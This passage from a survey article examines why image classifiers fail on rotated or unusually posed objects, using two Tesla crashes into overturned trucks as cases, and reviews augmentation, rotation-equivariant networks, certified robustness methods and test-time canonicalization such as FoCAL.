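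Li and colleagues also found candidate objects without having to recognise them. Their program takes distance measurements from a laser scanner, removes the points that belong to the ground, and groups the rest into separate objects. An overturned truck would show up in such data as a large obstacle, however a classifier labelled it.

### The crash in Taiwan

On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into an overturned truck on a motorway in Taiwan. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the truck had rolled over at 6:35 in the morning, and its driver had got out and stood near the central reservation. The Tesla arrived nine minutes later, and the truck's driver had to jump out of its way before it hit the cargo area.

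The truck lay on its side across two lanes, and the Tesla struck its top, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 218*. The Tesla's camera must therefore have faced the top of the truck, which people on the ground hardly ever photograph.

Police said the Tesla's driver claimed to have been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, at 110 kilometres per hour, and to have expected the car to detect obstacles and slow down. They were still investigating the cause at the time of the report. The Drive's *Autopilot blamed for Teslas crash into overturned truck* describes smoke coming from the tyres in the video about two seconds before the impact. A car at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 61 metres in two seconds, so the braking began too late to prevent the collision. The driver said he had pressed the brake himself.

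Other people soon offered explanations. One Tesla owner suggested that the sensors could not interpret the truck's odd shape. Others blamed its white paint or the sun's reflection. A car expert said that the automatic brake was meant for moving vehicles and would only give a warning for a stationary object. Only the first explanation involves pose, and none of these people had the car's data.

The video gives a reason to doubt that the truck's pose fully explains why the car failed to react to it. The car also headed straight for the truck's driver, who was standing upright in the lane, and did not visibly slow down for him. Standing people are among the most common sights in any training set for street scenes. Whatever prevented the car from reacting to him may also have prevented it from reacting to the truck.

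### The crash in Fontana

On 5 May 2021, at about 2:30 in the morning, another Model 3 struck an overturned truck on a motorway near Fontana, California. The crash killed the Tesla's 35-year-old driver and injured the truck driver and a motorist who had stopped to help. Reuters, citing the California Highway Patrol, reported that the truck had overturned five minutes earlier and was blocking two lanes. The Highway Patrol did not at first mention whether Autopilot was on.

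The Highway Patrol then changed its account twice in two days. On 13 May it announced that its preliminary investigation had found that Autopilot "was engaged" before the crash. It withdrew this statement on 14 May, as InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later* recounts. Claims Journal's *Tesla Crash Victim Lauded ‘Full Self-Driving’ in Videos on Tiktok* (2021) quotes the correction, which said that there had "not been a final determination" of the driving mode. The Associated Press accordingly reported that the car "may have been" on Autopilot.

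The US road safety agency NHTSA opened its 29th special investigation into a crash involving a Tesla. The decision to investigate did not establish the cause of the crash.

The driver had earlier posted videos of himself in the car without his hands on the wheel or his foot on the pedals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* (2021). This makes inattention plausible, but the videos come from other journeys. It was also dark, and the truck had been there for only five minutes, so an attentive driver might have struggled to avoid it too.

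### From an unusual pose to a collision

A truck's pose causes a crash only if the camera's detector misses the truck because of its orientation, the other sensors fail to compensate, and the driver reacts too late. The detector, the other sensors and the driver can each also fail for other reasons. *Savvy* (2024) lists possible causes of earlier crashes with automated vehicles, which show how much can go wrong after the detector has run.

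The sensors of an Uber test car detected a pedestrian six seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before the impact. The changing labels may have contributed to this 4.7-second delay after the car first detected her.

In one Tesla crash, the system acted only when camera and radar agreed, and *Savvy* lists an ignored radar detection as a possible cause. Under such a rule, a camera that fails to recognise an overturned truck could cancel a correct radar signal. The system could also fail to act if the camera recognised the truck but the radar did not confirm it. Another Tesla sped up and hit a stationary fire truck after the vehicle in front left the lane. Fire trucks in their normal position are familiar objects, so a car can evidently hit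 a stationary truck even when its pose is not unusual.

The camera recordings and the detector's output from the two crashes would help show whether the truck's pose was responsible. If the detector reported the truck in time, the fault lies in a later step. If it did not, engineers could replace the overturned truck in the same frames with an upright one, at the same distance and in the same light, and run the detector again. There would be good evidence that the pose caused the failure only if the detector then found the truck.

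## Training and network designs that resist rotation

Training sets contain few rotated pictures, so the obvious remedy is to create more. Random augmentation rotates and shifts each training picture by a new random amount every time the program uses it. Engstrom and colleagues drew these amounts from the same range they used for testing, which was up to 30° of rotation and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width. This nearly solved the problem for handwritten digits, raising accuracy under the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift from 26.0% to 95.8%. The method worked less well on photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes a second method, worst-of-10 training.

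| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, random change | CIFAR-10, worst change | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, random change | ImageNet, worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 56 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by less than three. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten. The 1.5-point gain slightly understates the benefit, because a picture that the network misclassifies before any change also counts as wrong in the worst case. Of the ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly when unchanged, 50% stayed correct under every change with augmentation,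 compared with 41% without it, but the augmented network started with fewer correct pictures.

In separate tests of rotation and shift, the ImageNet network's accuracy under the worst rotation rose slightly, from 45.0% to 47.3%, but its accuracy under the worst shift fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. The network also did better on randomly changed pictures than on unchanged ones, as if straight pictures without black corners had become unusual. The cause is unclear. The range of changes can't be the whole cause, since worst-of-10 training used the same range and lost no accuracy on unchanged pictures.

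### Training on the worst of ten changes

Random augmentation spends most of its effort on changes that the network already handles. Worst-of-10 training looks for the ones it does not. For each training picture, the program draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift, computes the loss for each altered copy, and trains only on the copy with the highest loss. It approximately solves

min over w of (1/N) Σ [ max over j = 1, …, 10 of L(w, Tⱼ(xᵢ)) ],

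where w again stands for the network's weights and T₁ to T₁₀ for the ten changes, which the program draws afresh each time. This is per-image adversarial training with random tries in place of the gradient search, which works badly for rotation.

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as much computing time as ordinary training. An ordinary training step runs the picture forward through the network once and then backward once to compute the gradient. Worst-of-10 training needs ten forward runs and one backward run, or eleven runs instead of two. Trying all 775 combinations for every picture would take nearly 400 times as long as ordinary training.

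Training with a wider range of rotations, up to 40°, raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 a little further, to 71.2%, but lowered it on ImageNet to 50.2%. Having the network label several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each image, then using the most common label, helped on both datasets. Combined with worst-of-10 training, this gave 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Engstrom and colleagues expect that a more reliable search for the worst change would improve training further. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents such a search for combinations of rotation, shift and scaling. It treats the allowed changes as a box, tests the change at the centre, and cuts the box into thirds. It then keeps cutting the boxes most likely to contain something worse, either because the network did badly at their centres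 or because they are still large. With enough tries it converges on the worst change, provided there is a limit to how fast the network's output can vary. The search takes a few seconds for a ResNet50 and one ImageNet picture, which is fast enough for testing, but at three seconds per picture, a single pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training pictures would take about 45 days.

Wang and colleagues used the search to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers. Networks with more weights tended to resist these changes better, and adding layers seemed to help more than widening them. Larger networks are usually more accurate on unchanged pictures too, which may explain part of their advantage.

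More recent training methods add other terms to the loss. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) regularises a network's attributions, which measure how much each part of a picture contributes to the label. A vision transformer trained this way classified 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and outperformed the rival methods on rotated, shifted, warped and rescaled pictures. A network can evidently become robust to rotation without the ten-point drop in accuracy that random augmentation caused in the older network.

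### One filter in four orientations

Cohen and Welling build rotated copies of the filters into the network, so it doesn't have to learn them from examples as it does with augmentation. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with weights of +1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the bottom responds when a picture is brighter above than below. If the pixels in part of a picture have values of 120 in the top row, 100 in the middle and 80 in the bottom, the filter's response is 3 × 120 − 3 × 80 = 120.

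The network also applies the same weights turned anticlockwise by 90°, 180° and 270°. The copy at 90° has its +1 weights in the left column, so it compares left with right and gives 0 for this picture. The table shows all four responses before and after the picture itself turns anticlockwise.

| Picture turned by | Filter at 0° | Filter at 90° | Filter at 180° | Filter at 270° | Largest response |
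|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 120 | 0 | −120 | 0 | 120 |
| 90° | 0 | 120 | 0 | −120 | 120 |
| 45° | 85 | 85 | −85 | −85 | 85 |

In an ordinary network with only the first filter, the response would drop from 120 to 0 after a quarter turn. In the new layer, the same turn only shifts the four numbers by one place, which makes the layer equivariant. Taking the largest of the four, a step called pooling, gives an invariant result.

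The next layer receives four maps for each filter instead of one. To rotate one of this layer's filters, the network rotates the weights for each map and moves them to the map for the next orientation. Every layer can therefore pass on the orientation, and the network needs to pool over orientations only at the end. If it pooled earlier, a horizontal and a vertical stroke would give the same response, and later layers would have trouble distinguishing two strokes that cross from two that run side by side.

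Cohen and Welling tested networks with rotated filters on 50,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. Using filters in four orientations lowered it to 3.21% with pooling after every layer and to 2.28% with pooling only at the end. The last network had half as many filters per layer, to keep the number of weights about the same. Rotated filters also lowered one network's error rate from 9.44% to 8.84% on CIFAR-10, where most pictures are upright. Small details such as edges occur at every angle even in upright objects.

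### Between the quarter turns

Rotating the image by a quarter turn needs no interpolation, so the responses move with it exactly. At 45°, no copy of the filter matches the image, and the largest response falls by 29% (last row of the table).

Adding more orientations narrows the gaps between them. With eight copies, the picture is never more than 22.5° from the nearest one, and the response in the example would fall by at most 8%. But a filter turned by 45° no longer fits the square grid, so its weights are approximations. Interpolation also alters the turned picture. Weiler and Cesa (2019) note in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* that only quarter turns and mirror reflections can be exact on a pixel grid. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses their software to build a network with eight orientations and describes it as exact for every multiple of 45°, but this is true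 only for an ideal picture without pixels.

The approximation works well enough in practice. On rotated digits, Weiler and Cesa report an error rate of 2.87% for an ordinary network, 1.02% for one with four orientations, 0.84% with eight and 0.80% with twelve. Using sixteen or twenty orientations brought no further gain. All these networks, including the ordinary one, were trained on randomly rotated digits, so the design reduced error beyond what augmentation alone achieved.

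### When orientation carries meaning

A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A network whose output stays exactly the same under a half turn must give both digits the same label, so one of the two answers must be wrong. Weiler and Cesa mention 2 and 5 as another such pair. The problem extends beyond digits, since a half turn also changes a left-pointing arrow into a right-pointing one.

Full rotation invariance does little harm on handwritten digits, because few people write a 9 that is exactly a rotated 6. On upright digits, a fully invariant network with sixteen orientations had an error rate of 0.95%, compared with 0.82% for a similar network without rotated filters, a difference of about 65 mistakes in 50,000. When Weiler and Cesa dropped the invariance requirement before the last convolutional layer, the rate fell to 0.75%. Such a network recognises strokes at any angle but can still distinguish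 an upright digit from an upside-down one. It is probably the better choice for pictures that may be tilted but not upside down, with some augmentation to cover the tilt.

### Changes of pose

Rotated filters cannot protect a classifier against every change of pose. A photograph of a truck's side does not show its roof, and rearranging pixels or filters will not produce one. Singhal and colleagues therefore include three-dimensional changes of viewpoint among the transformations that equivariant networks do not cover.

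The guarantee applies only when the whole picture turns, so it does not cover even a car on its roof, seen from behind. The car's image is close to a half turn of a familiar one, but the road has not turned with it. Filters whose input contains only the car should respond much as they do to an upright car, while those whose input contains both car and road receive a combination that appears in neither upright nor turned training pictures.

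Training can cover such cases if it includes pictures from the right viewpoints. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a method that looks for the viewpoints a classifier handles worst. For each object i it solves

min over w of Σ [ max over pᵢ of the average of L(w, picture of object i from viewpoint v) ],

where the viewpoints v come from a probability distribution pᵢ. The attack adjusts pᵢ until the average loss is high, and training then adjusts the weights w to lower it. The distribution is a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters, so it can cover several bad regions at once, such as views from below and views from directly above. A single worst viewpoint would teach the network about only one of them.

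*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps searching for bad viewpoints as the classifier changes. Alcorn and colleagues had retrained on a fixed set of poses, which helped little with new objects. The newer method also lets objects of the same category share a distribution of bad viewpoints, since a viewpoint that is bad for one chair is often bad for another.

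They report significant improvements for various classifiers, and they built a large test collection called ImageNet-V+. But they generated this collection with the same attack that supplies the training viewpoints, so a classifier that does well on it may still fail on poses that arise in other ways, such as in an accident. The problem persisted in 2025, when Singhal and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of CLIP was much less accurate from difficult viewpoints. Some drop was inevitable because they had ranked the viewpoints by difficulty.

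### Bounding every angle in a small interval

A certificate must cover every angle in the range, including those between the two-degree steps of the test grid. Researchers cannot test infinitely many rotated images, so they calculate limits on how much a rotation can change each pixel.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how one such method, DeepG, does this for a small interval of angles:

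1. Turn the picture by several sample angles within the interval. For each pixel, fit one straight line just below the sampled values and another just above them.
2. Calculate the fastest rate at which the pixel's distance from each line can change with the angle.
3. Use this rate to work out how far the pixel could stray beyond the lines between the samples, and move the lines outwards by that amount.
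4. Pass these limits through the network's layers. The certificate holds if the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

Suppose a pixel's value is 0.4 levels above the lower line at the middle of a stretch 0.1° wide, and this distance changes by at most 10 levels per degree. Either end of the stretch is 0.05° from the middle, so the distance can shrink by at most 0.5 levels. The pixel's value could then be as much as 0.1 levels below the line, so the program has to lower the line by 0.1 levels.

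Narrow intervals give much better results, because the limits for a wide interval also allow many pictures that no rotation would produce. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the method certified 86% of handwritten digits with 6° intervals and 98% with 1° intervals. The network classified 98% of the upright digits correctly, so with 1° intervals the proof succeeded for every correctly classified digit. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several line segments per pixel to tighten the limits instead of narrowing the intervals. This certified 91% of digits with 6° intervals, but it does not scale well to large networks.

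On the computer that Cohen and colleagues used, DeepG needed 211 seconds per digit, and about 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 picture for rotations of up to 10°. Their own version, Super-DeepG, replaces the step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It certified the same shares, 98% of digits and 65% of CIFAR-10 pictures, in 0.4 seconds per digit and 7.6 seconds per picture. Part of the gain comes from the hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor. The speed made it possible to try TinyImageNet, where Super-DeepG certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5°. These tests used only 100 pictures each, so the percentages could easily be off by several points.

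Engineers can also train the network so that the proof becomes easier. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduced a cruder but much faster way to calculate the limits and included them in the training loss. With this training, the method certified 63.2% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures against rotations of up to 10°, and the network's accuracy on upright pictures was 80.5%. The method checked 100,000 intervals of 0.0002° per picture in about a second. On a network without this training, it certified at most 23% of pictures, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

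### Smoothing with a correction for interpolation

Calculating limits layer by layer becomes too loose for large ImageNet networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the layers altogether. The classifier labels many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common label. If that label wins clearly, a small change to the picture cannot overturn it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of this kind. The label stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

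R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ a lower limit on the probability of the winning label and p₂ an upper limit on that of the runner-up. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Replacing the noise in randomized smoothing with random rotations does not directly give a guarantee in degrees. The guarantee would require two 15° turns to produce the same picture as one 30° turn, but interpolation blurs the picture each time, so the results differ slightly. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) accounts for this difference by bounding the interpolation error.

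Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, go back to pixel noise and use it to bridge the gaps between sampled angles. They turn the picture by many closely spaced angles αᵢ and compute R at each. Then they calculate

M = max over α of [ min over i of ‖x(α) − x(αᵢ)‖₂ ],

where x(α) is the picture turned by α. M is the greatest distance from any turned picture to its nearest sample. If the classifier gives the right label at every sample and M is smaller than the smallest R, no angle in the range can change the label.

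Finding a safe upper limit for M requires many more angles, but the extra angles take little computation. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 sampled angles, with about 200 finer steps between neighbours. The network has to label noisy copies, up to 10,000 per angle, only at the 556 sampled angles. The finer steps need only pixel distances and, as in DeepG, a limit on how fast those distances can change. The method also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, about 21% of its area, because corners moving in and out of the frame would cause sudden jumps.

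The table lists the certified results for rotation. The smoothing results hold with 99.9% confidence for each image, and the others are deterministic.

| Pictures | Largest rotation either way | Method | Pictures tested | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30° | Super-DeepG | 100 | 98.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 30° | Training with fast limits | 10,000 | 94.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 50° | Smoothing (TSS) | 500 | 97.4 |
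| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Super-DeepG | 100 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Training with fast limits | 10,000 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Smoothing (TSS) | 500 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30° | Smoothing (TSS) | 500 | 63.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 5° | Super-DeepG | 100 | 18.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 5° | Training with fast limits | 10,000 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet | 30° | Smoothing (TSS) | 500 | 30.4 |

### Certified and measured accuracy

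None of these certificates covers shifts, so a fair comparison with worst-of-10 training has to use rotations alone. Under the worst of 31 rotations of up to 30°, the worst-of-10 networks of Engstrom and colleagues correctly classified 81.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 61.1% of ImageNet pictures. The certified figures for the same range are 63.6% and 30.4%, which are 18 and 31 points lower.

The proofs account for less than half of this difference. Li and colleagues also attacked their own smoothed networks with rotations and measured accuracies of 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on ImageNet, so the certificates understate the networks' true accuracy under rotation by at most about 6 and 7 points. The remaining 13 and 23 points are the gap between the smoothed networks and the worst-of-10 networks when both are tested with attacks, though the attacks and test pictures differed.

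On upright ImageNet pictures, a smoothed network's accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network, probably because the smoothed network has to recognise pictures through noise. Halving the noise raised its accuracy to 55.6%, but R became so small that certified accuracy fell to 9.8%. Doubling the original noise lowered accuracy to 32.2% and certified accuracy to 20.0%.

On ImageNet, smoothing is a poor tradeoff. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, the undefended network still classified 37.0% of images correctly, within a point of the smoothed network. Smoothing lowers accuracy on upright images by 28 points and provides a proof of robustness, but adds hardly any resistance to rotation.

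## Turning the picture upright before classifying it

A company may be unable to retrain its classifier because it rents the model and has no access to the weights, or it may not want to retrain a large model to handle a few tilted pictures. Several defences therefore leave the classifier as it is and change the picture it receives.

### Voting over turned copies

Engstrom and colleagues combined worst-of-10 training with voting over slightly altered copies of the picture, but voting does not require retraining. Their program turns each copy by a random angle of up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of the picture's size. If an attacker has found a harmful angle, a further random turn will often move the picture away from it. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show accuracy under the worst of the same 775 combinations of rotation and shift.

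| Pictures and training | Unchanged, no vote | Unchanged, vote | Worst change, no vote | Worst change, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 98.7 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 72.4 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

Voting helped on ImageNet but hurt on MNIST. A majority vote amplifies whatever the classifier usually does. If three copies each have an independent 70% chance of getting the right label, at least two are right 78% of the time. If the chance is 40%, that figure drops to 35%. The extra turns can also tilt a digit further, so one that the attacker has turned by 30° may end up at 45°. Ordinary training does not prepare a network for digits tilted that far, which probably explains the MNIST result.

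A vote can also include rotations around the full circle. Singhal and colleagues tried this with CLIP on CIFAR-10 pictures turned by random multiples of 45°, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 82.8%. Choosing one good orientation worked better than voting across all of them, raising accuracy to 93.7%.

### Predicting the angle

The most direct way to find how far an image has been rotated is to train a second network to predict the angle. Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) did this in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, working with a commercial service whose internals they could not see. When they rotated one street photograph by 120°, the service's top label changed from "landmark" to "architecture", which is vaguer but not exactly wrong.

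They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 41,372 street photographs to choose among 360 angles. Their program turns the picture back by the chosen angle, then runs the network again because the first correction sometimes leaves the picture upside down. It then trims the black border and sends the result to Google. On 100 test photographs, the labels after correction were much closer to the original ones. The border may have made the task too easy, though, because the slant of a picture's edges shows its angle. The exception is a half turn, which leaves a rectangle looking the same, and half turns are the errors the second run is meant to fix.

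Woehrer (2026) removed this clue in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* by cropping away the borders. The best network's average error on COCO photographs was 3.76°, and 97.3% of its predictions were within 10° of the true angle. More than half of the remaining errors were close to 90° or 180°, typically on close-ups and symmetric scenes.

Even a small error rate matters if most pictures are already upright. *Which Way Is Up?* reports that two orientation classifiers corrected 95% to 100% of turned photographs but also turned 3% to 5% of the upright ones. If 20 of 1,000 photographs are sideways, a corrector that fixes 97% of them and wrongly turns 4% of the rest will repair about 19 photographs and spoil about 39. A third tool, which estimates the direction of gravity, turned none of the 407 upright photographs and corrected 97% of the sideways ones but only 15% of the upside-down ones. Vision-language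 models are not an obvious replacement either, because those tested in *RotBench* were bad at distinguishing 90° from 270°.

Many cameras record the orientation in a tag inside the picture file, which takes almost no computation to read. But the tag can be missing or wrong. In one collection, the camera's original files marked all 34 sideways photographs as upright.

### Choosing the most typical version

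Canonicalisation can also work without predicting an angle. The program tries every allowed change t, gives each result a score E, called its energy, and picks the change with the lowest score:

h(x) = argmin over t of E(t(x)).

The classifier then receives the picture after the change h(x). A low energy should mean that the picture looks typical. Suppose a photograph of a dog has an energy of 2 when upright, 7 after a quarter turn, 5 after a half turn and 6 after a three-quarter turn. The table shows the energies the program finds for each starting position.

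| Picture arrives turned by | No further turn | 90° more | 180° more | 270° more | Chosen turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | **2** | 7 | 5 | 6 | none |
| 90° | 7 | 5 | 6 | **2** | 270° |
| 180° | 5 | 6 | **2** | 7 | 180° |
| 270° | 6 | **2** | 7 | 5 | 90° |

Every row contains the same four pictures in a different order, so the same picture always has the lowest energy, and the classifier gives the same label whatever the starting angle. Neither E nor the classifier has to be equivariant. Kaba and colleagues proved this for energy scores in general, under mild conditions.

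The argument holds only if the starting angle is one of the allowed turns. If the picture starts at 20° and the program tries only quarter turns, the candidates are at 20°, 110°, 200° and 290°, and none is upright. With turns of 45°, interpolation and lost corners also make the candidates differ slightly from row to row.

The argument does not show that the chosen picture is the right way up. As Singhal and colleagues put it, "invariant" does not imply "correct". If the energy were lowest for the upside-down dog, the program would turn every copy upside down, and the classifier could be consistently wrong.

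Earlier canonicalisers dealt with this through training. Kaba and colleagues trained the canonicaliser together with the classifier, as *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) recounts. PRLC, the method of *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023), adds a term that pulls the canonicaliser towards the orientation of the training pictures. *CP²* (2025) gives this term as

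L = −average of log p(no turn | x),

where the average runs over upright training pictures, so the loss is high whenever the canonicaliser wants to turn one of them. Without the term, a ResNet-50 classified 93.3% of upright CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 93.0% of turned ones. Singhal and colleagues measured 96.1% and 95.1% with it.

### FoCAL

PRLC needs new training for each collection of pictures. FoCAL, the method of Singhal and colleagues, takes its energy from two large models that already exist. One is CLIP, which compares the picture with a phrase for each label:

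E = (average similarity) − 0.5 · (highest similarity).

The energy is low when one label fits well and the others do not. For example, if an upright picture has similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.08 to three labels, its energy is 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. If the turned picture has similarities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.16, its energy is 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07, so the program chooses the upright one.

The other model is Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise to a candidate, has the model predict that noise, and uses the average squared error of the prediction as the energy. The error tends to be small for pictures like those the model was trained on. FoCAL can add the two energies, with weights that Singhal and colleagues tuned on small sets of training or validation pictures.

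With eight rotations, the program tries them all. For changes with a continuous range, it uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the energies found so far to choose the next candidate. This typically takes 50 to 100 tries.

The table shows the ImageNet results for random multiples of 45°, in percent.

| Classifier | Upright, no correction | Upright, PRLC | Upright, FoCAL | Turned, no correction | Turned, PRLC | Turned, FoCAL |
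|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| ViT | 79.4 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 73.9 |

FoCAL recovered much of the accuracy lost to rotation. Its comparison with PRLC is somewhat unfair, because it includes collections that PRLC's canonicalisers had not been trained on. On the three collections they had been trained for, FoCAL's lead on rotated pictures was at most 2.2 points.

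The loss on upright pictures is a bigger problem. If a share q of the pictures arrives randomly turned and the rest upright, FoCAL improves ResNet-50's overall accuracy only when 13.4q > 8.9(1 − q), so q must exceed 40%. The threshold is 35% for ViT and 22% for CLIP. Few ordinary cameras produce that many turned pictures. Plain CLIP was also more accurate on turned pictures than ResNet-50 with FoCAL, so someone with the computing power to run CLIP eight times per picture might do better to replace the classifier.

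These tests used only the CLIP energy, to save computation. In a separate comparison, CLIP alone found the right orientation 68.9% of the time, Stable Diffusion alone 82.7%, and the two together 89.5%. The full method might therefore have done better on ImageNet, at a higher cost:

| Task | Candidates | Diffusion steps | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CIFAR and ImageNet | 8 | 0 | 0.47 |
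| Rotation, COCO segmentation | 4 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Three-dimensional views | 61 | 5 | 13.3 |

Singhal and colleagues had not optimised the code, and the candidates could run in parallel. Still, a car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour covers 14 metres in 0.47 seconds and about 400 metres in 13.3 seconds.

### Leaving upright pictures alone

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss on upright pictures. The researchers point out that any measure of how unusual a picture looks to a classifier can serve as the energy. They compared about twenty such measures and nine search methods. The best measures used the distance between the picture's features inside the network and those of training pictures.

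Their program turns a picture only if its score S passes two checks:

S(x) > τ and S(t(x)) < S(x),

where τ is a threshold and t the best change found. The picture has to look unusual to begin with, and the change has to make it look more typical. This kept most of the accuracy on unaltered pictures, but it gave up part of the gain on altered ones because the program skipped some that needed correcting.

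Retraining still works better where it is possible. Lindner and colleagues tested classifiers on handwritten characters that they had rotated, rescaled and sheared. A classifier trained with augmentation was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the best canonicaliser that needed no training. They also used a score to send unusual characters to the augmented classifier and the rest to the ordinary one, and this beat canonicalisation with the two checks.

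### Pictures with no clear upright

A plain disc looks the same at every angle, so all its candidates tie. This does no harm, because the classifier receives the same picture whichever candidate wins. A tie or near-tie between different pictures is more troublesome. If a fork photographed from above has an energy of 2.00 pointing left and 2.01 pointing right, a trace of noise can reverse the order and turn the classifier's input by 180°. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that the method of Kaba and colleagues does not guarantee continuity, the property that a tiny change to the picture has only a tiny effect on the output. The paper's own variant, in which the classifier scores the candidates, does guarantee it.

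A 6 and a 9 of the same shape also produce the same rotated candidates, so canonicalisation with any energy function cannot tell them apart, and neither can a fully invariant network.

### One overturned car in an upright scene

Like rotated filters, these corrections assume that the whole picture has turned. If only a car has turned over, no candidate shows both the car and the road upright. The road, buildings and sky usually fill more of the picture than the car, so the unrotated picture will probably have the lowest energy. If the program turns the picture to correct the car, it also turns every other car upside down.

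Lindner and colleagues ran a test close to this case on SI-Score, a collection of ImageNet objects cut out, rotated and pasted onto different backgrounds. Turning the whole frame to its most typical angle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%, and averaging over 16 rotations gave 54.9%. Whole-frame correction can therefore help even when only the object has turned. But a pasted background gives a classifier less information about the object than a real road does, and Lindner and colleagues warn that it makes these pictures unusually easy to flag as abnormal.

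Lindner and colleagues suggest that future work correct each object's rotation separately. This requires finding the overturned car first, and a detector may miss it for the same reason that the classifier mislabels it. The laser-scanner method in *CODA* finds obstacles without recognising them, so it could supply the cropped image of the car.

When a whole scene turns, its picture doesn't necessarily rotate. *SAVLA* (2026), a paper on robot arms, considers a table-top scene that turns about the vertical axis, where rotating the image about its centre would misalign everything. Its method instead calculates how a flat table would look after the turn and warps the image to match. This suits a flat table, but it can't reveal the hidden side of a solid object such as a truck.

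### Views that the camera did not see

FoCAL's three-dimensional version estimates the side of an object that the picture doesn't show. It uses TRELLIS, a program that builds a three-dimensional model of the object from one picture and leaves out the background. FoCAL then renders this model from other directions and passes the view with the lowest energy to the classifier. On computer-generated objects seen from their worst viewpoints, accuracy rose from 12% to 62%.

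The result on real objects is less impressive than it looks. Singhal and colleagues selected video frames in which the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 0.3. FoCAL raised accuracy on these frames from 5.7% to 49.5%, but turning the flat picture by a random angle raised it to 38.8%. Since the classifier handled these frames badly, almost any change was likely to help. Always using one fixed view of the TRELLIS model gave 45.9%, so choosing the view by energy added only 3.6 points.

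The guarantee of invariance also disappears, because two photographs of a truck from different sides lead to two different models, and the candidates are no longer the same pictures in a different order. If a photograph shows only the truck's roof, TRELLIS has to generate the wheels and the cab without seeing them. It could just as easily produce a plain box, and every view of that box would mislead the classifier.

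### Attacking the orientation step

An attacker may find it easier to fool the program that turns the picture than the classifier that follows it. A faint change to an upright picture could make the program turn it to an angle at which the classifier fails.

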